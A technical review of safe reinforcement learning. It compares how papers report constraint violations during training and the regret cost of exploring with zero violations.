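In a Point task from Safety Gym, a run that stays exactly at budget contains 250,000 unsafe steps. A team that tries 20 settings with three seeds each carries out 60 such runs, which contain 15 million unsafe steps. If the team then repeats the best setting with three new seeds for the results table, the runs in the table account for 750,000 unsafe steps, or about 5% of the total. The true total would probably be higher, because some of the rejected settings would exceed the budget.

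*CRAX* describes its hyperparameter search in enough detail to compare it with the reported experiment. For PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest version of Goal, the search tables list 11 combinations of general settings, trained for 300 million steps each, and three learning rates for the multiplier, trained for 500 million steps each. With three seeds each, the search took 14.4 billion steps, almost three times the 5 billion used for the ten reported runs, although the same settings were also used for other tasks. The search tables give the final cost of each combination but no measure of violations during training.

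How much this matters depends on where the team searches for settings. If it tunes them in a simulator and then trains once on a robot, only that run puts the robot at risk. If the settings do not carry over, the team has to search on the robot, and the published run is then a small part of the risk. A paper can cover both cases by reporting the number of settings tried, the number of runs abandoned, where the runs took place and their total safety cost.

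### Ten recent papers

A sample of ten papers from 2025 and 2026 with experiments on constrained learning gives some idea of recent practice. Four came from a search for methods tested on Safety-Gymnasium: *SGPC*, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and the paper by Wagner and colleagues. The other six were discussed earlier, most of them because they measure violations during learning, so the sample favours papers that report such numbers.

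| Paper | Main evidence on safety | Number for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| *CRAX* | Final cost and cumulative violation | Yes |
| *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* | Average cost and violation rate in training | Yes |
| Pandit and colleagues | Total positive violation | Yes |
| *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* | Signed violation with a floor at zero | Yes, but for a fraction of the trajectories |
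| Belouadah and colleagues | Violation frequency after the first 30% of training | Partial |
| *TraCeS* | Final cost, with separate training curves | Not in the main results |
| Wagner and colleagues | Final scores, including a safety probability | Not in the main results |
| *SGPC* | Test cost curves | Not in the main results |
| *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | Cost curves | Not in the main results |
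| *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | Plotted comparison with other methods | Not in the main results |

At least four of the ten papers give a safety number for the whole training run. The true count could be higher, because some papers may give this number only in an appendix, as *CRAX* does with its cumulative violation. None of the four papers from the search gives such a number in its main Safety-Gymnasium comparison. Ten papers chosen this way cannot support an estimate of how common such reporting is in the field.

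### When leaving them out is reasonable

Ray and colleagues accepted that violations during training in simulation usually harm nobody, so a paper about such training may have no reason to report them. Ji and colleagues suggest that future work could move policies refined in Safety-Gymnasium onto physical robots. If the robot then stops learning, the final policy's cost is the right thing to measure.

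Requiring every paper to report total training violations also carries a risk. Researchers might compete to lower the total by exploring cautiously in simulators, even when bolder exploration would do no real harm and produce a safer final policy.

The defence does not apply to a paper that claims to explore safely or recommends its method for learning on real equipment. Huang and colleagues claim safe behaviour from the beginning of training, and readers can check that claim using their cost rate. Any team that has kept its logs can calculate the cost rate with one addition and one division, so effort is not a reason to leave it out. Papers on simulated training could include the cost rate for readers who want to train on hardware, without treating it as a measure of success.

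### What a complete report would contain

- The return and episodic cost of the final policy on each task, with the number of test episodes, the rule for choosing the checkpoint and whether exploration noise was on
- The cost rate and positive violation over all training steps, calculated from the policy that gathered the data and given in the original units
- The number of seeds, the results for each one and how many exceeded the budget
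- The cost of pretraining, warm-up periods and stored data, listed separately
- The number of settings tried and runs abandoned, with their total steps and cost
- The cost and length of every training episode, in a public file

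## Methods that reduce training violations, judged by their counts

Several studies have published enough data from training to show whether a method makes learning safer. Some methods have low violation counts because they need less experience, others because they start with a trained policy, a model of the robot or a stricter cost limit. This difference matters when choosing a method, because a team without a good model of the robot can't expect the same low count from a method that depends on one.

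### A cautious cost estimate in a learned model

Model-based learners such as LAMBDA can make many of their mistakes in a learned model of the environment. But the model is least accurate where the learner has little data, so a plan that looks safe in the model can be unsafe in the environment itself.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by making uncertain plans look more costly. Their method, CAP, replaces the predicted cost of each step with

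$$\tilde{c}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ measures the model's uncertainty about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of that uncertainty. Suppose a plan has a predicted cost of 20 and a total uncertainty of 8, and the limit is 25. With $\kappa=1$ the plan counts as 28 and CAP rejects it, but with $\kappa=0.5$ it counts as 24 and is acceptable.

For a robot with ordinary sensors, CAP trains five networks that each predict a range of possible next states, and $u$ is the widest of the five ranges. To choose an action, the planner tries 500 random 30-step action sequences in the model. Among the sequences within the cost limit, it keeps the 50 with the highest reward, then generates new sequences similar to them and repeats. If fewer than 50 are within the limit, it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost.

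After each episode, CAP compares the real cost with the limit $d$ and adjusts the weight:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big).$$

The update to $\kappa$ looks like the multiplier update in a Lagrangian method, but a multiplier that starts at zero has no effect until violations have built up. CAP's planner applies the limit from the start, and $\kappa$, which starts above zero, only determines how far to trust the model.

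Ma and colleagues tested CAP on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a speed limit of half the average speed of an unconstrained PPO agent. They counted each episode over that limit as a violation.

| Method | Training episodes | Episodes over the limit | Final return | Final cost (limit 152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 1,456 | 144 |
| CAP with $\kappa$ fixed at 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,093 | 112 |
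| CAP with no penalty ($\kappa=0$) | 100 | 80 | 1,588 | 198 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 1,437 | 151 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 203 | 1,591 | 160 |

CAP matched PPO-Lagrangian's return with far fewer violations and needed no prior data. The comparison depends on how long the agents have trained, though. After 100 episodes, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS had no violations because their robots had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit.

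When CAP ran without its penalty, the robot learned to run quickly and then broke the limit in most episodes. Fixing the penalty's weight at 1 prevented every violation but reduced the return by a quarter. In this task, then, the penalty prevented the violations, and adapting its weight recovered reward. A designer would not know the right fixed weight beforehand, and a weight of 0.1 led to 70 violations.

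Adapting the weight also improved safety in a simpler test on 100 randomly generated grids. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies in each run exceeded the limit. The best fixed weight reduced this average to 0.7, and the adaptive weight reduced it to zero. The return with the adaptive weight was only about 1% lower than without a penalty.

CAP did less well on Car-Racing, where the agent sees the track as an image from above. Each step in which a wheel skids has a cost of 1, and the limit is zero, so a single skid makes the episode a violation. CAP exceeded the limit in 93 of 200 training episodes, compared with 172 for FOCOPS and 101 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian's count then stopped rising, but only because its car had learned to stand still. CAP's car learned to drive, though its final cost of 0.4 was still above the limit. With a limit of zero, even the skids the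 agent learns from count as violations. A fixed weight of 1 reduced CAP's count to 30, but the return dropped from 21.7 to 6.2.

### Cautious choices without a model

A model-free agent cannot test plans in advance, but it can train a safety critic, a network that predicts an action's future cost. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2022) uses one to choose actions during training. At each step the policy proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

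This works only if the critic does not underestimate danger. CDMPO therefore trains the critic to predict the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average. It also adds a term to the critic's training that raises the predicted cost of the actions the policy currently proposes, relative to the cautious actions the agent has already taken.

On CarGoal1, a Safety Gym task with a budget of 25, CDMPO had 109 violations during training with one proposed action per step and no added term. The count fell to 74 with five proposals and 60 with ten. Adding the term reduced it to 20 and also improved the return. The method needed no earlier data or model of the robot.

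These four counts are limited because they only compare versions of CDMPO with each other. For the other algorithms, Zhang and colleagues provide only training curves. In these curves, CDMPO had the highest return and fewer violations, while WCSAC had nearly as few violations but earned much less reward.

The table of counts also has no unit. Training lasted 10 million steps, and Zhang and colleagues recorded their measures every 30,000 steps, or about 333 times. The best version was over budget for about 6% of training if a violation is a recorded average above 25, or 0.2% if it is a single episode above 25.

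### Near-zero cost at the end of training

SafeDreamer is known for a cost close to zero. It learns a model of the environment, often from camera images alone, and has two versions. One plans 15 steps ahead and picks the highest-reward plan whose predicted cost is within the limit. The other trains a policy inside the model with a Lagrangian penalty. In the image tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost budget at 2 instead of the usual 25. The Lagrangian version had a final cost 94.3% lower than LAMBDA's, with similar reward.

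Their claim to be the first to reach nearly zero cost in these image tasks refers to "final performance". They also claim safe behaviour from the beginning of training, but this is harder to check because they show the training cost rate only as curves.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) later reported the missing numbers in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. They trained SafeDreamer and several other algorithms for 5 million steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using sensor readings instead of images. These are the results for two of the tasks. Training cost is the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000, so a budget of 25 per episode equals a training cost of 25 if episodes last 1,000 steps.

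| Method | PointGoal2: return | Final cost | Training cost | CarGoal1: return | Final cost | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 (no constraint) | 27.4 | 179.0 | 164.1 | 34.8 | 51.2 | 56.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 25 | 2.0 | 33.7 | 57.0 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 | 1.8 | 35.9 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 21.4 |
| SafeDreamer | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 | 6.6 | 0 | 12.7 |
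| SPOWL | 13.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 11.3 |

SafeDreamer ended both tasks with a cost of zero, but it took about 110,000 unsafe steps while training on PointGoal2. Its near-zero cost therefore applies only to the trained policy. Its training cost was still low for the field and, on average, within the usual budget. Latyshev and colleagues tested SafeDreamer as a competitor to their own method and used different inputs from those in Huang and colleagues' main experiments, so the original version may have done better.

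Latyshev and colleagues' method, SPOWL, combines a cautious policy with short plans made in a learned model. The agent follows a plan only if the plan's first action has a predicted return at least as high as that of the policy's action and a predicted cost no higher. SPOWL had a higher return than SafeDreamer on all seven tasks but a lower training cost on only two of them. Compared with the unconstrained return, it lost about 10% on CarGoal1 and half on PointGoal2. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training. On DoggoGoal1, for example, SPOWL took about 143,000 unsafe steps during training, although its final cost was 0.3.

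He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, claim zero violations for "converged policies", so their claim also excludes training. They find that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fail to reach zero cost even when the budget is zero, and attribute this to the cost function. They add a second, artificial cost, which a small network calculates from the robot's hazard sensors. In the version they selected, this cost applies just outside each hazard, so the robot learns to keep its distance.

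An evolutionary search produced the network. Each stage trains agents with 50 candidate networks, using both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and then randomly changes the best tenth. The reported results exclude the violations in these 100 training runs per stage. The artificial cost also reduced the reward, but it worked on other tasks and with a second robot, so a team with the same sensors could reuse it without repeating the search. That team would benefit from data that somebody else had collected unsafely in a simulator.

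### Learning on a physical race car

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on real hardware with their method, SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, a safety critic predicts the future cost if the agent takes a new action and then returns to the cautious policy. As in CAP, uncertainty in the learned model raises the prediction. If the cost so far plus the predicted cost is below the budget, the agent takes the new action. Otherwise, it follows the cautious policy.

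Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10. An action with a predicted future cost of 12 is acceptable because the total is 22, but if uncertainty adds 5 to the prediction, the total becomes 27 and the cautious policy takes over. Practice episodes in the learned model end whenever this switch would happen, which teaches the agent to find better routes that do not trigger it.

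Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose true dynamics differed from those in which its cautious starting policy had trained. They recorded the highest average cost at any point in training, so one bad policy was enough to fail. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks. Three other methods started from the same cautious policy, but not all of them stayed within budget on every task. On tasks where one of them did, SOOPER's return was similar or higher.

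In the hardware experiment, a small remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The control system sent 60 commands per second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's return, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that an agent can learn safely on a real machine, although an average across runs does not rule out a collision in a single episode. The experiment doesn't show whether another method would have been less safe on the same car.

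*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but the policies were trained in simulation, so the demonstrations don't measure how many violations occur when learning on hardware.

### Where the gains come from

On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian had about 64 times as many violations as CAP. CAP trained for a tenth as many episodes, which accounts for a factor of 10. It also exceeded the limit in 1.7% of episodes, compared with 10.8% for PPO-Lagrangian, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 6. Needing fewer episodes therefore contributed more to the reduction, but it would not have been enough alone, since CAP without its penalty had 80 violations in the same 100 episodes.

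A lower cost target can also account for much of a reduction. When Latyshev and colleagues cut PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 2 on CarGoal1, its training cost fell from 34.5 to 21.4 per 1,000 steps. That drop is more than half of the difference in training cost between PPO-Lagrangian at the usual budget and SPOWL, which has a target of almost zero. But PPO-Lagrangian lost most of its return, while SPOWL's return was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's at either budget. On PointButton1, the lower budget made no difference to training cost. Comparing a method that has a target of zero with a baseline that has a target of 25 therefore exaggerates the method's benefit by an amount that varies between tasks.

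The lowest counts come from studies that give the agent outside knowledge. SOOPER needs a cautious policy, which on PointGoal1 came from 2 million recorded steps, and a full count would include any violations that occurred while collecting them. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the robot and reports close to zero violations throughout training. In an air hockey task, its faster movements could cause small violations because the model left out motor torques and the low-level controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a backup controller that overrides unsafe actions, and recorded no violations on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

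By 2026, learners with such help had reached zero or almost zero violations in the tasks tested. Learners that started without any help were still far from zero. Across the seven tasks that Latyshev and colleagues tested, SafeDreamer and SPOWL took between 7 and 29 unsafe steps per 1,000 during training, or roughly 35,000 to 143,000 in 5 million.

### Why counts from different papers can seldom be ranked

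The first obstacle to comparing these methods is that papers measure violations differently. Ma and colleagues count episodes over the limit, Latyshev and colleagues count unsafe steps, and Wendl and colleagues record the highest average cost. Converting one measure into another requires the cost of every episode. Even with that data, two measures can conflict, as the violation rate and the average excess did in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*.

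Tasks with similar names can also define cost differently. In the hazard tasks of He and colleagues, the cost is the robot's depth inside the hazard, while in the standard Safety Gym tasks it is 1 for each step inside a hazard. A robot that clips the edges of many hazards would have a much lower cost under the first definition.

Results can differ even when the algorithm, robot, task and budget are nominally the same. In the 2022 tests of LAMBDA, PPO-Lagrangian took fewer unsafe steps during training than CPO on PointGoal1, 29 per 1,000 against 42. Latyshev and colleagues found the opposite, with 36 for PPO-Lagrangian and 27.5 for CPO. The first study measured after 1 million steps and the second after 5 million, and they used different versions of the benchmark and probably different settings. A new method could therefore appear to beat an old one because the old one's count came from a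 different paper.

An algorithm can also have a low count because it failed to learn, as FOCOPS did on the humanoid running task. On DoggoGoal1, CPO had the lowest training cost of the algorithms Latyshev and colleagues tested, but its return was zero.

Some papers report training violations only for their own method. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the number of violations for its method and the point in training by which 90% of them had occurred. It omits these figures for the baselines on the grounds that the baselines' formulation of the problem does not include a count of violations. A researcher could still have counted the baselines' unsafe steps in the same environments.

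Running every method under one protocol would remove most of these obstacles. *CRAX* compares training violations this way, but it includes none of the newer methods with the lowest counts.

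## Learning without exceeding the limit, and its price in reward

Theorists have worked out what outside help lets a learner keep every policy within the safety limit from the first episode, and how much reward the learner gives up by doing so. They measure this loss as reward regret, the reward lost relative to the best safe policy.

### What the learner has to know beforehand

An agent that knows nothing about costs has no way to choose a safe first policy. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) make this point in *Safety in the Face of Adversity* about a related problem without states, where even the learner's first choice might break the constraint unless it knows a safe starting point.

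*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a stronger result. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can both keep every policy within budget with high probability and have reward regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is true even when each episode is a single choice.

Researchers usually assume that the learner knows a safe baseline policy and its expected cost $c_0$, which is strictly below the budget $d$. The difference, $d_0=d-c_0$, is the baseline margin. With a budget of 25, a baseline with an expected cost of 15 per episode has a margin of 10. Stradi and colleagues note that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint.

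The baseline does not have to be good at the task, and running it alone teaches the agent too little. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that the baseline does not explore all states and actions, so the agent cannot simply run it until it has an accurate model and then switch to the best policy.

The learner also needs to know the size of the margin, or at least a lower bound on it. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the learner can measure the margin by running the baseline repeatedly until the average cost is clearly under budget. These runs cause no violations because the baseline is safe. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

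### Optimistic choices and pessimistic checks

S-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, shows how a learner can use the baseline to explore. Like the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, it keeps an average cost for each state and action, with a margin of error that shrinks with more visits. Before each episode, it takes three steps:

1. It subtracts the margin of error from the average costs and, among the policies that these low estimates put within budget, chooses a promising candidate.
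2. It adds the margin of error to the average costs and assumes the least favourable behaviour of the environment that fits the data. This gives an upper bound $w$ on the candidate's expected cost.
3. If $w$ is within budget, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it makes a random choice between the baseline and the candidate, and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode.

The optimism in step 1 prevents the algorithm from ruling out the best safe policy just because it has little data about it. The pessimism in step 2 keeps that optimism from causing violations. The probability of choosing the baseline is

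$$p=\frac{w-d}{w-c_0}.$$

Suppose the candidate's cost bound is 40, the budget is 25 and the baseline's cost is 15. Then the probability of choosing the baseline is $p=15/25=0.6$, and the expected cost is at most $0.6\times15+0.4\times40=25$. The baseline is 10 under budget and is chosen with probability 0.6, which offsets the candidate's excess of up to 15 with probability 0.4.

At the start, the algorithm has to assume that a candidate could incur the maximum possible cost. In a 1,000-step episode where each step costs at most 1, $w$ is 1,000 and $p$ is about 0.99, so the agent tries a candidate in roughly one episode out of 100. As data accumulate, $w$ falls, and $p$ drops to 0.23 at $w=28$ and to zero at $w=25$. A smaller margin between the baseline's cost and the limit makes the start much slower. If the baseline's cost is 24 instead of 15, the agent tries its first candidate in only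 about one episode out of 1,000.

The algorithms of Liu and colleagues and of Bura and colleagues run a new policy only if its pessimistic cost is within budget, rather than using this random choice. They encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward of unfamiliar actions. At first the margins of error are so wide that even the baseline fails the pessimistic test, so these algorithms start by running only the baseline.

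### How the price has fallen

Liu and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner with a safe baseline policy can avoid all violations while its reward regret grows only as $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ episodes. When the margin $d_0$ between the baseline's expected cost and the limit is below 1, their bound grows as $\sqrt{N}/d_0+1/d_0^2$, ignoring factors that depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps. The second term comes largely from the opening phase.

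When Bura and colleagues implemented this algorithm, OptPess-LP, they found it so cautious that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds optimism about how the environment behaves. It plans with the most favourable model that fits its data, and it raises its pessimistic cost estimates enough to cover the error this might cause. This change lowers the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, which is about 32 for a problem with 1,000 states.

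In one experiment, a wireless base station sent media to a device, and the learner had to keep the device's buffer from running empty. The learner could use the faster service for an average of five of the ten steps in each episode, and the baseline used it for one. Over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP stayed within the five-step limit throughout, while a linear programming method by Efroni and colleagues exceeded it substantially. OptPess-LP's cumulative loss of reward was still growing steadily when DOPE's had begun to level off.

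Bura and colleagues also tried baselines with different margins. Less cautious baselines, which have smaller margins, led to modestly lower regret. The bounds get worse as the margin shrinks, but they describe the worst case. In an actual task, a baseline with a small margin may earn more reward and explore more.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the caution further with DOPE+. When DOPE estimates how much an inaccurate model could distort its cost prediction, it assumes the largest possible future cost at every step. But an episode of $H$ steps can cost at most $H$ in total, so these worst cases cannot all happen together. Yu and colleagues prove that the variances of future cost over an episode add up to at most $2H^2$, compared with $H^3$ under the worst-case assumption. This lowers the regret bound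 by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

The opening phase also became shorter. For five states, five actions, five steps and a margin of 1, the formulas give about 390,000 baseline episodes for OptPess-LP, 78,000 for DOPE and 16,000 for DOPE+, before constants and logarithms. But the constants matter a great deal. The proof for DOPE+ adds a term to each cost estimate that here is more than 6 million divided by the number of visits. No policy can pass the pessimistic test until that term is below 1, so the agent would run the baseline for more than 6 million episodes.

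Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a problem with three states and 30 steps per episode. Over 200,000 episodes and five runs, neither algorithm violated the constraint, and DOPE+ had lower regret. This is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it. With the constants from the proof, DOPE+ would still have been running the baseline when the experiment ended, so the experiment presumably used smaller constants.

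S-OPS solves a harder problem, in which rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. Its shortfall in reward is measured against the single safe policy that would have earned the most over the whole run. Stradi and colleagues proved a bound on this shortfall that grows as $\sqrt{N}/d_0^2$ for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improved the bound to $\sqrt{N}/d_0$ without changing the algorithm's method. They used the fact that a candidate with a high cost bound rarely runs, so errors in its estimated cost have less effect.

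### Searching for a better baseline

Zuo and Stradi then asked whether the learner has to keep the baseline it was given. A different policy may have a much larger margin, and the learner could explore faster with that policy as its baseline. They write $\rho$ for the largest margin of any policy, which the learner does not know at the start.

The new algorithm, MA-OPS, first ignores reward and searches for a policy with a large margin. It calculates an optimistic estimate of $\rho$ and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it is testing. During the search, it mixes that policy with the original baseline by the same rule as S-OPS, so it causes no violations. It ends the search once it has a policy whose margin is at least half the optimistic estimate of $\rho$, then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline.

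The search takes on the order of $1/(d_0\rho)$ episodes, and the total reward regret grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d_0\,\rho}.$$

The original margin now affects only the second term, which does not grow with the length of the run. For $N=10{,}000$, $d_0=0.05$ and $\rho=0.5$, the formula gives $200+40=240$, ignoring constants, logarithms and problem size.

| Algorithm | Growth of the bound on reward regret | Value in this example |
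|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $\sqrt{N}/d_0+1/d_0^2$ | 2,400 |
| DOPE | $\sqrt{N}/d_0$, without terms that do not grow with $N$ | 2,000 |
| DOPE+ | $\sqrt{N}/d_0+1/d_0^2$ | 2,400 |
| S-OPS, original proof | $\sqrt{N}/d_0^2$ | 40,000 |
| S-OPS, new proof | $\sqrt{N}/d_0$ | 2,000 |
| MA-OPS | $\sqrt{N}/\rho+1/(d_0\rho)$ | 240 |

If each episode has one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than 10,000 in total reward over 10,000 episodes, so the original S-OPS bound is uninformative in this example. The MA-OPS bound is about an eighth of the new S-OPS bound.

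The possible gain depends on how far the first baseline's cost is below the budget. Costs are never negative, so $\rho$ cannot exceed the budget. With a budget of 25 and a baseline cost of 15, $\rho$ is at most 2.5 times the baseline margin, so a search could reduce the main term by at most that factor. With a baseline cost of 24, the factor could be as high as 25. A search can also help when the baseline is safer than the designer can prove, because the algorithm can use only the proven margin. Zuo and Stradi ran no experiments, so it is unclear how large the improvement would be in practice.

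### Why the price cannot fall much further

Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound of the same form. Any algorithm that keeps every policy within budget with high probability must have reward regret on the order of $\sqrt{N}/\rho+1/(d_0\rho)$ in some environment. MA-OPS is therefore optimal in its dependence on $N$, $d_0$ and $\rho$, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires $\rho \le 1/8$ and at least $1/(d_0\rho)$ episodes. The example above has $\rho=0.5$, so the lower bound does not apply to it, though the upper bound does.

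The $\sqrt{N}/\rho$ term arises because a learner cannot detect very small violations. Suppose a rewarding action has an average cost equal to the budget in one environment and 0.01 above it in another. Over 10,000 episodes, random variation in the observed costs can hide a difference of about this size. To be safe in both environments, the learner has to mix in a safer action that earns less. If the safer action is 0.125 under budget, the learner must choose it about 7% of the time, or in roughly 740 episodes. In the first environment, where the rewarding action is within budget, this loses reward without preventing any violation.

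The $1/(d_0\rho)$ term comes from the search for a better baseline. For example, a learner may have a baseline with a margin of $d_0 = 0.02$ and two rewarding actions, one with a margin of $\rho = 0.1$ and the other over budget, without knowing which is which. It can safely give the two actions a combined probability of only about $d_0/\rho = 0.2$. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\rho^2 = 100$ trials, so the search takes about 500 episodes, and the learner runs the baseline in most of them.

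Allowing a few violations does not remove the main source of reward regret, the $\sqrt{N}/\rho$ term. Stradi and colleagues had already shown that this term applies to any algorithm whose positive violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$. The linear programming methods of Efroni and colleagues avoid it by allowing violation to grow at that rate. In the example with $N=10{,}000$ and $\rho=0.5$, their formula gives 100 for both reward regret and positive violation, while MA-OPS has a reward regret of 240 and no violation. These figures leave out constants, so they are only a rough guide to the tradeoff, but they suggest that avoiding all violations can add fairly little regret when some policy has a large margin.

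### When nobody knows a safe policy

If a safe policy exists but the learner does not know it, it has to risk some violations to find it. CV-OPS, another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, confines these violations to an initial search, in which it ignores reward and learns to reduce cost until its average cost is clearly below the limit. It then runs S-OPS with a random mixture of the policies it has tried as the baseline, using a cautious estimate of how far the mixture's cost is below the limit.

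With high probability, the positive violation of CV-OPS stays below a constant on the order of $1/\rho^4$, however long the run. Ignoring other factors, this constant is 16 for $\rho=0.5$ and 10,000 for $\rho=0.1$. At $\rho=0.1$, a bound that grows as $\sqrt{N}$ is smaller until the run reaches 100 million episodes. A constant bound is therefore most useful when some policy is well within budget or the agent will keep learning for a very long time.

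Liu and colleagues also have an algorithm for this case, but it bounds only the signed violation by a constant, so later safe episodes may offset early unsafe ones.

### Expected cost and single episodes

All these guarantees apply to each policy's expected cost and hold with high probability over the whole run, so unsafe steps still occur and a single episode can exceed the limit.

The random choice in S-OPS and MA-OPS weakens the guarantee further. The theorem treats the baseline, the candidate and the random choice between them as one policy, and guarantees only that this combined policy's expected cost is within budget. In the example with a cost bound of 40, the agent runs the candidate in 40% of episodes, and the candidate's expected cost could be as high as 40.

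Suppose a learner has a cost budget of 25 and tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between a policy with a cost of 50 and one with a cost of 0. Its expected cost is 25, so its positive violation is zero, yet about half its episodes have a cost of 50. For a robot that a single bad episode could wreck, this is no safer than alternating between the two policies, which would count as a violation in every second episode.

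Zuo and Stradi do prove that this effect is limited in S-OPS. The candidates' total possible excess cost, weighted by how often they run, grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. If we counted the violations of the policies that S-OPS actually runs, the total would therefore grow at about the same rate as for the linear programming methods of Efroni and colleagues. DOPE and DOPE+ avoid this form of the problem because each policy they run is within budget by itself, although that policy may still choose its actions at random.

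These theorems cannot cover a budget of zero, because costs are never negative and so no baseline policy can be under that budget by a positive margin. They therefore do not apply to the catastrophic failures for which Wagner and colleagues recommend a zero budget.

### When the assumptions fail

Overstating the baseline's safety margin can cause violations. If the baseline in the example has a true expected cost of 22 rather than the assumed 15, the mixture's expected cost can reach $0.6\times22+0.4\times40=29.2$, which exceeds the budget of 25. Understating the margin is safe but slows exploration, so when the baseline's cost is uncertain, a high estimate is the safer choice.

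The proofs behind these algorithms assume finitely many states and actions, which Bura and colleagues list as a limitation. Zuo and Stradi cite extensions to problems with linear features, but these do not cover neural networks. For neural networks, the evidence for similar methods is experimental, as in SOOPER's race car experiment.

S-OPS also assumes that costs come from a fixed distribution and that actions keep having the same effects, though it allows rewards to change. If a floor becomes slippery, the old data could make a dangerous action look safe.

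Hamoud and colleagues show that zero violation is still possible under changing constraints if the changes are slow. Their learner uses a known bound on how much the constraint can change between rounds and keeps at least that much margin below the limit. If the constraint value can rise by at most 0.1 per round, a choice that would have been 0.1 under the limit in the last round is safe in the next. Regret stays sublinear only if the average change per round shrinks as the run gets longer. After a large, sudden change, it may be impossible for any learner to guarantee safety.

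The safety thresholds may also be unknown, as when a self-driving car enters an area with unfamiliar rules. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study a learner that has to estimate them from experience. Their guarantee allows signed violation to grow as $\sqrt{N}$.
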